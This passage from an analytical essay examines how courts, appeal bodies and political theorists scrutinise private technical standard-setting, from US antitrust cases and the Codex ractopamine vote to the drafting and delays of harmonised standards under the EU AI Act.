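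These panels judge the developer's procedure, not the technical merits of the standard. If an appeal succeeds, ANSI can withhold or withdraw the title "American National Standard" and can suspend the developer's accreditation. ANSI also audits developers, normally every five years, so it can find faults nobody has complained about.

ANSI cannot stop a developer from publishing the same text under its own name. This limits the remedy, because an agency may still incorporate the standard. However, OMB's preference for voluntary consensus standards makes a finding of unfair procedure awkward for the agency.

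### Antitrust liability

Standards committees bring together competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law when they agree on what may be sold. American courts accept these committees because common standards can help buyers, but two Supreme Court cases show what happens when firms abuse a committee.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler code that the society had written and 46 states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a new version with a time delay and began to win customers from the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped word a letter asking the society whether a delay was acceptable. The society's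 staff sent the letter to the chairman to answer. His reply suggested that such a device might be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers.

The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The two men had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the justices reasoned that the society was best able to prevent such abuse. Because successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their loss, the ruling gave every American standards body a strong financial reason to police conflicts of interest. In 2004 Congress limited this liability to actual damages for standards bodies that register their activities with the government, but not for the companies on their committees.

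*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) arose from a 1980 vote on the NFPA's electrical code. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and asked the NFPA to permit it in the code, which then allowed steel. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to the association's annual meeting. Steel producers recruited 230 people, including the wife of an Allied sales director, to join the association and vote no, and spent more than 100,000 dollars on their fees and travel. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

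Indian Head lost its appeal within the NFPA because the steel companies had circumvented the association's rules without breaking them. It then sued Allied, which argued that it had merely been trying to influence the many governments that adopt the code, and that the law protects lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because a private association whose members include competitors is not a legislature, even if lawmakers routinely adopt its text. The justices added that standard-setting deserves tolerance when it rests on objective expert judgement and on procedures that keep interested firms from biasing it.

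The plaintiffs in both cases won by showing how interested firms had obtained the result, and the judges did not have to decide whether the device or the plastic tubing was safe. A company that merely disagrees with a committee's technical judgement generally loses. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), an appeals court held that a trade association does not break antitrust law merely by delaying or refusing approval of a product, so long as buyers and sellers remain free to ignore its view. European competition law is similar. In 2010 the General Court upheld the Commission's rejection of a complaint by the Swedish firm EMC Development against the European cement standard, partly because CEN's procedure had been open and transparent.

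### Free movement of goods

EU law on the free movement of goods mainly restrains governments. In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012), the Court of Justice applied it to the DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water trades that wrote standards for pipe fittings and certified products against them. The DVGW introduced a test requiring a fitting's seal to withstand water at 110 °C for 3,000 hours. Fra.bo, an Italian manufacturer, did not submit its fitting to this test, and the DVGW refused to renew its certificate.

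German law presumed that fittings with the DVGW's certificate were fit for the public water supply. Fra.bo could in theory prove by other means that its fitting was safe, but this was expensive, and almost all German customers bought only certified fittings. The Court concluded that the DVGW in practice controlled entry to the German market and therefore had to respect the free movement of goods as a government would. The German court then had to consider whether the restriction was justified.

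Courts can therefore review a private body's rules because of the legal effect attached to them, even though the body has no public mandate. The ruling covers a body whose certificates carry a legal advantage and whose market leaves no practical alternative. It is less clear that it covers CENELEC's oven standard, because that standard's legal effect depends on a separate Commission decision, which a challenger could contest instead.

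### When courts examine the content

Free-movement law requires judges to examine a standard's content more closely than antitrust law does. To decide whether a 3,000-hour test is justified, a court must consider what the test protects and whether a less restrictive one would do. Judges also look at substance when a public authority has adopted the text. An American court can set aside a regulation that incorporates a standard if the agency ignored important evidence or cannot reasonably explain the limit. The judges review the agency's reasons rather than the committee's, and defer to them if they are plausible.

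The Court of Justice can interpret a cited standard, but it has not struck one down for being too lax. A legal challenge is more likely to target the decision to cite the standard. A consumer group would have trouble bringing that challenge directly in the EU courts, because private parties must normally show that an act affects them directly and individually. It could instead raise the issue before a national judge, who may refer it to the Court.

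A negligence claim can challenge the content of a standard even when the body that wrote it followed every procedure. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, before a test for the virus existed. The association, whose standards blood banks generally followed, had advised against a substitute test that would have identified some infected donors. New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed patients a duty of care and upheld a jury's finding that it had been negligent. A California appeals court refused to impose such a duty in a similar case in 1999, and many judges share its worry that liability would discourage people from writing safety standards.

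A parent whose child burned a hand could use several of the checks in the table, but none of them would let a judge write 55 °C into the standard.

| Check | Who can start it | What it tests | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to read a cited standard (EU) | Anyone | Whether the public interest outweighs commercial interests | Access only |
| Appeal in ISO or IEC | A national body | Compliance with the rules and, within limits, effects on trade, safety, health and the environment | The boards can send the matter back to the committee |
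| Appeal in ANSI's system | Anyone directly and materially affected | Fair procedure | Approval as an American National Standard, or the developer's accreditation |
| Formal objection (EU) | A member state or the European Parliament | Whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements | The Commission can restrict or withdraw its legal effect |
| Lawsuit against an agency that incorporated a standard (US) | Someone the rule harms | The agency's powers and reasons | The court can cancel the rule, but the standard survives as a voluntary text |
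| Antitrust lawsuit (US) | An injured competitor or customer, or the government | Whether interested firms distorted the process | Damages, or an order to stop the conduct |
| Free-movement claim (EU) | A firm shut out of a market | Whether the restriction is justified | The court can refuse to apply the requirement |
| Negligence claim (some US states) | An injured person | Whether the authors took reasonable care | Damages |
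| WTO dispute | A government | Whether a regulation departs from an international standard without good reason | The other government's regulation |

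## Arguments over what makes expert standard-setting legitimate

Courts and appeal boards mostly check how a committee reached its decision. They rarely ask why a committee should decide how many burns are acceptable. Some theorists base its legitimacy on expertise and results, others on fair procedure, a mixture of criteria, or elections. More sceptical theorists doubt that better procedure can make up for unequal power.

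### Expertise and results

In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Majone (1998) defended regulators who work at a distance from elected politicians, mainly because their promises are more credible. A parliament cannot bind its successor, so nobody can rely on its promises beyond the next election. Once an electricity company has built a power station, it cannot move it, and politicians may win votes by setting prices below the company's long-run costs. A company that expects this will invest too little. An independent regulator can keep its promises because it does not face voters. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from exploiting the utilities. Majone did not think expertise alone justified independence, since politicians write detailed tax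 laws and can hire consultants.

The argument applies well to bank capital rules, because a government gains from lax rules now and a later government pays for the crisis. It applies less well to ovens, although a manufacturer that builds a production line around a 65 °C limit also wants that limit to stay in place after elections.

Majone's conditions were that regulators should have narrow tasks and give reasons, and that politicians should be able to overrule them openly and at some political risk. In Germany, the economics minister could approve a merger that the Cartel Office had blocked, but first had to obtain the opinion of another independent commission, and ministers rarely overruled the office. Majone was less satisfied with the European Central Bank, whose status the member states could change only by unanimous treaty amendment.

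Majone also conceded that politicians can hand over powers but "cannot transfer their own legitimacy". This is a bigger problem for standards committees than for the agencies he studied. Legislators create an agency, appoint its heads and set its budget, but they do none of this for the oven committee, which also has no duty to count burns after it publishes the limit. Majone would design better controls, for example by making the ministry's reference to the standard expire unless the committee reports on burns. He would not expect much from simply inviting more people to take part. In *Is the European Constitutional Settlement Really Successful and Stable?* (2006), he wrote that participation and deliberation do not necessarily create legitimacy and may even create more dissension.

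### Fair procedure

Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) observed in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* that much global governance resembles the work of government departments. If so, the tools that restrain officials at home can restrain global bodies too. The main ones are advance notice, a chance to comment, a duty to give reasons, and independent review. They applied the idea to treaty organisations such as the WTO and to informal networks such as the Basel Committee, but acknowledged that this body of law was not yet unified.

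This approach does not need a world parliament, and a body can adopt one tool at a time, as the IASB did when it stopped allowing changes without consultation. For Codex, Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, discussed having every government keep a public file on each draft, listing the interests it had consulted and its delegation's members. Delegates who could point to strong feeling at home might bargain harder, though he warned that positions could also become more rigid and block useful standards.

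Critics reply that courts give these procedures their force. An American agency that ignores serious comments may lose a lawsuit, but nobody can sue Codex over a standard. Some scholars want WTO tribunals to provide that check by denying legal effect to standards made through a poor process, as the Appellate Body did with the dolphin-safe definition. Pereira doubted that trade tribunals could make up for unequal representation inside Codex. A committee can also follow every step and still choose a bad limit.

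He defended Codex by comparing it with national regulators, which also have broad mandates and rely on industry's knowledge. He thought it unfair to judge Codex without asking how well national regulators perform. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that returning decisions to national ministries would solve the problem, but it doesn't show that either arrangement is good enough.

### Several criteria at once

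Buchanan and Keohane proposed three criteria for global institutions:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** No feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

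Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. An institution may fail one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are worse. They argue that outsiders must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who judges the institution and by what measure. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the World Bank, which was highly accountable, but to its largest donors.

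Buchanan and Keohane argue that outsiders can seldom tell whether an institution solves a problem better than an alternative would, but they can tell whether it withholds the information they would need to judge. An institution that persistently withholds this information should therefore be presumed illegitimate. On this test Codex, which posts its standards online and normally meets in public, does better than ISO, which sells its standards and keeps most committee documents among participants.

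Buchanan and Keohane's criteria are too coarse to settle a dispute about a particular limit. Neither 65 °C nor 55 °C violates a basic human right, and they don't specify how many criteria an institution must meet. But they meant the criteria to show whether critics should try to reform an institution or reject it, not whether each of its rules is right. Publishing thousands of unreadable pages would not satisfy them either, because they count information only if people can afford it, understand it and have a motive to use it.

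### Elected decisions

Democratic critics accept that expert committees can decide technical questions, such as where to put a sensor, but not how many people may get burned. John Locke argued that a legislature holds power delegated by the people and cannot transfer it to others. In 1955 Marver Bernstein, a critic of American regulatory commissions, objected to "the substitution of the voice of the expert for the voice of the people" (quoted in Majone). ANEC and BEUC argue that European standards bodies lack both the democratic legitimacy and the expertise to set standards for everything.

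The best reason for this view is that people can speak at an open committee but cannot vote out members who decide badly, as they could with elected officials. A parent who spoke at the oven committee and lost has no further power over its members.

Buchanan and Keohane replied that this standard cannot be met globally, because many governments are undemocratic and no worldwide public debates common questions within an agreed framework. Even in a democracy, voters' influence becomes nominal after enough delegation. Parliaments also tend to disregard foreigners, so a parliament that set every oven limit might ignore the workers abroad who make the ovens. Majone added that legislators find it harder to agree once a bill spells out who pays and who benefits.

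Critics can accept most of this argument and still demand that Parliament decide how much harm is tolerable, even if it doesn't specify the test method. Legislators already make comparably detailed and divisive choices about taxes, which weakens the claim that they cannot make this one.

### Unequal power

Other critics expect any procedure to favour those who can afford to use it. When Pereira examined Codex, only 9 of the 157 international non-governmental organisations with observer status represented consumers. Industry representatives also sat in national delegations. He suspected that the fund that pays for delegates from developing countries might serve its donors. It lets donors influence whether officials work on food labels or on malaria, and it may bring more industry representatives into the delegations. He would rather have spent the money on training, because a country without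 scientists cannot support its position however many meetings it attends.

The international lawyer B. S. Chimni argued in *Co-option and Resistance* (2005) that powerful states can use global administrative law to make their dominance look acceptable, although weaker groups can also use it to resist that dominance. The World Bank example supports his worry, since more accountability to the same donors would have entrenched their control.

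Without multilateral institutions, strong states would act alone. Buchanan and Keohane think weak states have more to fear from that than from being dominated inside those institutions. A critic can agree and still reject a comment period as evidence of equal influence, because whose proposals end up in the text is a better measure.

### The ractopamine limits

The residue limits for ractopamine, which Codex adopted by a two-vote margin in 2012, are a useful test of these arguments. The limits rest on a safe daily intake that an expert panel of Codex's two parent agencies had calculated, mainly from a study of six healthy men. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, judged that study too weak to support any safe intake. The theorists above were not writing about the ractopamine vote, so the following applications are inferences.

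Majone's argument supports the panel more than the vote. The panel's scientists worked at a distance from governments, as he recommended, but the delegations that then made the decision had trade interests and no duty to give reasons. He also held that only elected politicians should resolve serious conflicts of value, and the treatment of animals is such a conflict.

Supporters of global administrative law could credit Codex with public records and two rounds of comments, but they would find no reasoned decision by the majority and no independent review. Codex rules also allow secret ballots, and members used one for the hormone standards. After a secret ballot, a parliament may be unable to learn how its own government voted.

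By Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, one close vote does not make Codex illegitimate. The limits adopted in that vote violate no undisputed human right, and they give exporters and importers a common benchmark. But Codex members have committed themselves to seeking consensus, so regularly adopting standards by margins of one or two votes would damage its integrity.

Democratic critics object that 69 governments helped set a benchmark for publics that had not elected them. The fact that the voters were governments rather than private experts partly meets this objection, though only some of those governments are accountable to an electorate.

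The result is difficult for critics who explain standards by power, because it was not simply a case of strong states imposing a rule on weak ones. Meat exporters and the drug's manufacturer gained, but the EU and China were on the losing side. The influence of an industry organised across several exporting countries might explain the result better, but showing this would require evidence of how each government formed its position.

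All five approaches support the conclusions that the panel's figure could not by itself determine whether Codex should adopt the limits, and that the majority owed the outvoted governments a reasoned answer. Critics of power would call such an answer insufficient, but they have no reason to oppose it. The approaches differ on whether a well-explained limit could carry legal weight in a country that voted against it. Majone, Kingsbury and colleagues, and Buchanan and Keohane could allow this, but a strict democratic critic would not unless that country's own legislature accepted the limit.

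### Separating technical from political questions

Codex tries to separate risk assessment from risk management to protect the science from manipulation. A panel of scientists assesses the risk, and governments then decide what to do about it. Pereira objected that the panel's report heavily influences everything that follows, although governments are not represented on the panel. Pereira also argued that even unbiased experts make choices that depend on values.

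The ractopamine calculation contains such a choice. The panel found no effect on the men's hearts at 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It divided this by 50, allowing a factor of 10 for differences between people and 5 for the small size of the study, and rounded the result to 1 microgram per kilogram a day. Scientists can check the 67 by running a larger study, but no study can establish that 50 is the right margin, because that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If the panel had used 500, the safe intake would have been a tenth as large.

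The claim is wrong if it means that scientists handle only facts, but it holds up better as a way of sorting the numbers in a report, since a panel can identify which figures it measured and which it chose. Codex principles already require risk assessments to state their assumptions and uncertainties and to record minority opinions. Governments could go further and set the safety margin themselves before they know what limit it produces, so that they can't pick whichever margin protects their farmers or exporters.

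### Whether legal effect raises the requirement

A narrow committee does little harm when its standard only helps buyers compare ovens, because buyers can ignore the standard. The people affected by a standard have a stronger claim to a say once one government can cite it against another. Yet Codex kept its simple-majority rule when the WTO treaties turned its recommendations into legal benchmarks.

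Glinski (2014), in *Competing Transnational Regimes under WTO Law*, argued that how legitimate a standard must be should depend on its legal effect. Under Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement, a standard protects a government that follows it. This mainly affects exporters' economic interests, so a representative business standard, or even a private label, could be legitimate enough. Under Article 2.4, a standard can limit a government that wants more protection for health or the environment, so it should reflect those public interests too.

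The distinction is sensible but hard to fit into the treaty. Both articles refer to "relevant international standards", and the same document can have both effects. A panel would have to recognise the oven standard when one government relied on it and disregard it when another resisted it. Requiring every standard to meet the level its strongest legal use demands would be simpler, though fewer private standards would then qualify.

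Bernstein and Hannah (2008), in *Non-State Global Standard Setting and the WTO*, worried about the legitimacy of the trade system itself. Drawing on the law and interviews with officials, they predicted that private certification schemes for forests, fisheries and fair trade would probably be recognized as international standards. They thought the WTO would lose public support if governments that adopted these schemes then faced legal challenges. They wanted WTO members to leave room for the schemes instead of writing more rules about which to accept. That would please campaigners in rich countries, but it would leave little recourse for the governments that regard such schemes as disguised discrimination against developing countries. No WTO panel has tested the prediction about recognition.

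### Whether consent passes down

Every WTO member accepted a treaty that names Codex, so one can argue that each has already consented to whatever Codex adopts, even standards it voted against. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly about the EU in 1993, when it held that the member states remained "lords of the Treaties" and could still leave.

State consent supports a treaty more strongly than it supports the expert standards to which the treaty gives legal weight. Glinski notes that governments negotiated the WTO treaties with little public debate. Parliaments could only accept or reject the result, and those that ratified in 1994 could not have seen a limit that Codex adopted in 2012. Majone thought that the democratic character of member states might legitimise bargains between governments, but not institutions whose task includes overriding a member's wishes. He was discussing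 the EU, but a Codex majority is in a similar position when its standard counts against the states it outvoted.

Buchanan and Keohane objected that a government without legitimacy cannot give it to an institution by consenting, and that a weak democracy's consent to the WTO is hardly voluntary because it cannot realistically stay out. They still presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights.

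Another difficulty is that countries have unequal stakes in a standard. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that the advantage of agreements between states over global democracy is that each state can choose whether to enter them. A country with much to lose can hold out for better terms. But WTO members gave up that freedom when they joined. In the ractopamine vote, a country that eats a great deal of pork had the same single vote as one that eats almost none.

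The remaining basis for legitimacy is the members' consent to a procedure. That consent can justify requiring a government to explain why it departs from a Codex limit, but not requiring it to accept the limit as correct. Whether WTO law stays within those bounds depends on how panels treat the explanation. Pereira thought the Appellate Body had made stricter protection virtually impossible, while the trade lawyer Robert Howse argued that its rulings improved democratic debate about risk. In October 2008, in a later stage of the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body told panels to ask whether a risk assessment rests on coherent reasoning and respectable science, not whether it is correct. That test is easier to reconcile with what the members agreed to.

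### Remedies and their costs

The Standardisation Governance Act that ANEC and BEUC proposed in January 2024 combines fair procedure with democratic limits on what standards may decide. It would bar harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and from covering religion, ideology and matters reserved for employers and trade unions. The German national standards body's standard on its own principles inspired the list. Before the Commission proposed a law that relied on standards, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board would check that the text was precise enough. A multidisciplinary board would replace the Commission's outside consultants, consider whether one company had dominated the work on a draft standard, and publish its assessment.

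Between 2016 and 2020, fewer than 28 per cent of the assessments by the Commission's outside consultants were positive, and each rejection delayed a standard. Broader grounds for rejection would probably add to the delay. The boundary would also be hard to draw, because almost any safety limit involves a judgement about how much protection people are entitled to, and the two groups admit that standards will never be free of such judgements.

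They also want the Commission to be able to require that standards be drafted in Europe. In 2023, about 70 per cent of CENELEC's harmonised standards were identical to IEC publications or based on them. Writing more of these standards separately would cost money and invite complaints under the TBT Agreement.

Public bodies could instead write the texts themselves, as the Commission does with common specifications. This suits democratic critics best, because an identifiable authority sets the limit and ministers or legislators can be blamed for it. It would also take many engineers. If officials revised each of the roughly 3,650 cited European standards every five years, and each revision took one official half a year, the work would occupy 365 people permanently. Half a year is a low estimate, since many standards take a committee years. Officials would still depend on manufacturers for data,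 so critics of power would gain less than they might expect. Legislators would need fewer staff if they set only the tolerable number of burns.

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a third arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. For ovens, one regulator might limit wall temperature and another might require a guard, as long as both kept burns below the target. This fits Majone's case for expertise and judgement by results, while leaving the choice of target to elected politicians.

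Private regulators would have a conflict of interest because the companies they judge would pay them. Bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies in the same way before 2008, and the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed. The government would therefore need enough expertise to audit the regulators, but it turned to private bodies because it lacked that expertise. It would also need outcomes it could count. A thousand burns a year would soon expose a lax oven regulator, but if the harm were rare and catastrophic, the government might have no clear evidence of failure until a catastrophe happened.

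## The standards for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 extends the New Approach to software that helps make decisions about people. Its most detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, such as lifts or medical devices, or serves a purpose listed in an annex to the act, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers, marking exams or assessing asylum claims.

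Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, log events, inform users and allow human oversight. Their systems must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Article 17 separately requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for controlling design, testing and follow-up after sale. Like the low-voltage directive that covers ovens, the act sets no figures for these requirements. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and engineers have to work out what that means for a given system.

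### The request and the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the act. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies to deliver standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. Legislators did not adopt the act until June 2024, so for more than a year the committee was working out the details of a law whose text could still change.

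In January 2025 the European Commission sent member states a draft amended request, *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). Later that year it adopted a replacement that matched the final AI Act. The new request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part.

As in other European committees, national standards bodies appoint JTC 21's experts and cast the votes. Other organisations can comment, and Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 with partner or liaison status, including the European network of equality bodies. Some outside groups also hold leadership posts. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation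 (ETUC) has led a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and a representative of the consumer group ANEC recently became its co-chair. The environmental coalition mostly monitors the work.

Seven Commission officials observe the committee, and five of them work in the unit that supervises the act's implementation. They explain the law and criticise drafts but do not write the text or vote.

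### The review of February 2025

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the act, using the checklist that the European Commission's outside consultants apply to other harmonised standards. According to the Commission, the main problems concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

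For AI standards, the Commission has decided to do the final assessment itself, with help from its own research centre, instead of relying on consultants. This brings the system closer to the Court of Justice's description in *James Elliott*, in which the Commission manages and monitors the work. Early comments on drafts should also reduce late failures, which were common when consultants did the checking. But the unit that advises JTC 21 on its drafts will also help judge the results, and officials may find it hard to reject a text that follows their own advice.

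The Commission also considered whether an existing international standard could be used. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and many companies are already certified to it. Officials concluded that it was unsuitable for Article 17 because it has a different objective and a different concept of risk. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company that sells a recruitment tool could reasonably treat unfair rejections as a small risk under ISO/IEC 42001 if they rarely lost it customers, but the act requires it to consider the harm to applicants.

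BSI (2026), the British national standards body, listed more practical gaps. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 covers a strategy for complying with the act, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. BSI sells standards, so it benefits when companies need another one, but its list supports the Commission's finding. The finding may also help the EU if another government complains at the WTO that the EU passed over an international standard.

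### Shortcuts and a postponement

By the autumn of 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed the original deadline and several drafts were far from finished. In mid-October their technical boards agreed on exceptional measures, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. The boards also allowed a draft that had passed its public enquiry to be published without a separate formal vote.

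The committee members' objections are understandable, because most outsiders have their best chance to change a text in the working group, where anyone present can propose different wording. If a small group writes the text and then asks for comments, outsiders have to argue against a finished draft. The enquiry remains open to everyone, but only national bodies can vote a draft down. However, the Commission's review had found problems with how the drafts fitted together, and a single small group could probably fix those more quickly than several working groups.

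Legislators then gave the committee more time. The duties for the listed uses, such as recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The proposal would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

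The Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates but dropped the link to the standards. The resulting regulation, 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Without it, the duties for listed uses would have applied six days later.

Dropping the link was sensible. Companies that will have to obey the standards supply many of the experts who write them, and under the Commission's proposal each month of delay in the committee could have postponed those companies' duties by a month. That would have been a bad incentive whether or not anyone was stalling. Even so, the delay in a private committee helped to postpone a statute. Providers of recruitment tools gained 16 months to comply, so job applicants will wait that much longer for the act's protection.

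### The first cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to be finished. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* records that the public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports that the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274 on 14 October.

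The quality management standard took nearly three years and five months from the Commission's first request. Harmonised standards take six years on average, so JTC 21 was faster than usual, though it still missed the act's timetable. This standard was probably also the easiest of the texts to write, because companies have used quality management standards for decades.

EN 18286 is for any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector, but mainly for providers of high-risk ones. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of related standards. Article 17 of the Act lists thirteen things that a quality management system must include, among them procedures for testing, managing data, monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents. A provider that applies EN 18286 is presumed to conform with Article 17, according to the law firm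 Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

The presumption does not extend to Articles 9 to 15. A company that sells a recruitment tool can use EN 18286 to show that it has decided who tests the tool for bias, when they test it and where they record the results, but the standard sets no limit on bias. ANEC, which contributed to the text from the beginning, expects it to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The standard may do so if better procedures lead companies to build better systems, but a company can follow every procedure and still sell a poor tool.

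When the Commission cited EN 18286, it had no standard to cite for the requirements that concern the systems themselves:

| Requirement | What a standard would have to settle for a recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Which harms to applicants the provider must look for, and how much risk may remain |
| Data (Article 10) | How closely the training data must resemble the people whom the tool will rank |
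| Logging (Article 12) | Which events the tool must record, so that someone can later trace a rejection |
| Information for users (Article 13) | What the employer must learn about the tool's errors |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | What a recruiter must be able to see and change |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | How to measure the tool's errors, and how many are acceptable |

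A standard on conformity assessment, which would tell providers and certifiers how to check all this, was also missing.

The effect of missing standards depends on the type of system. Under Article 43, a provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies faces, may assess its own system only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. Providers of systems for the other listed uses, including recruitment, assess their own systems whether or not standards exist. Without standards, they lose the presumption of conformity and must choose their own tests, which nobody outside the company has to approve before the system goes on sale.

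Companies can buy EN 18286 from a national standards body. The German body, DIN, sells its edition from 149.80 euros (DIN, 2026). Because the citation made the text part of EU law, anyone can also ask the Commission for a copy under the 2024 judgment on access.

### Common specifications under Article 41

The AI Act lets the Commission write the missing rules itself. Under Article 41, it can adopt common specifications if it has asked for a harmonised standard and one of four things has happened:

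- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards do not adequately address concerns about fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

The Commission must also not have cited a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, or expect to cite one within a reasonable period. It has to consult an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on its draft.

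Common specifications carry the usual presumption of conformity, and a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. They are a stopgap under Article 41, because the Commission must repeal them if it later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

The missed deadline arguably met one of the four conditions for common specifications in 2025. But in February 2026 the European Commission stated that it had no plans to adopt them. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the act's requirements. The shortcuts of October 2025 strengthened its case for waiting, because they gave it reason to expect the standards within a reasonable period. Guidance is quicker to produce than common specifications, but following it creates no presumption of conformity, and a court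 or a national authority can disagree with it.

Waiting also weakens accountability. The Commission would have to answer for an error limit it wrote itself, but when JTC 21 writes the limit, the Commission can say that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies, as it did in the same reply.

### Two counts of the committee

The case for leaving these choices to JTC 21 depends partly on who its members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of them in January 2025. Two months later, the committee's inclusiveness task group sent members a questionnaire. The two sets of findings seem to conflict.

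| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Basis | 143 members whose affiliations the group identified | Answers from experts in the working groups |
| Companies and consultancies | 55 per cent | Less than half, by subtraction |
| Civil society | 9 per cent | The Commission gives no separate figure |
| Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together | At most 45 per cent | More than half |

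Much of the gap could come from who counts as "independent". Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while a self-employed consultant answering the questionnaire might well have ticked "independent". In a sample of 143, 55 per cent is 79 people, which leaves 64 others. If eight of the 79 were consultants who called themselves independent, counting them with the others would reverse the majority, to 72 against 71.

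The two counts may also cover different people. Experts choose whether to answer a questionnaire, and those who care about diversity may be more likely to reply. Corporate Europe Observatory had to find out for itself where members worked, which is easier for some than for others.

The "more than half" figure is weaker evidence of whether the committee is balanced than the 9 per cent figure for civil society, which represents about 13 people in the sample. The larger figure combines groups with little in common, and a university engineer or an independent consultant does not necessarily speak for applicants whom a recruitment tool rejects. The Commission has not offered a competing number for civil society. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) pointed out that far more rights groups and experts were taking part than in other product-safety work, which is consistent with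 the 9 per cent figure because the usual number is close to zero.

People outside the committee cannot tell who employs its experts. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the platform's list of experts shows which national body appointed each one but not their employer. The Commission does not hold official statistics either. Even a perfect count would show only who is registered, not who writes the text. A company that pays an engineer to work on standards full time may have more influence than several volunteers.

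### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, so the complaint was about the Commission. The group wanted the Commission to make the standards bodies publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, to have consultants disclose their clients, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The group proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

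The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and listed the documents she wanted to inspect. She noted that the Commission had told the complainant it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with recent case law, including *James Elliott*.

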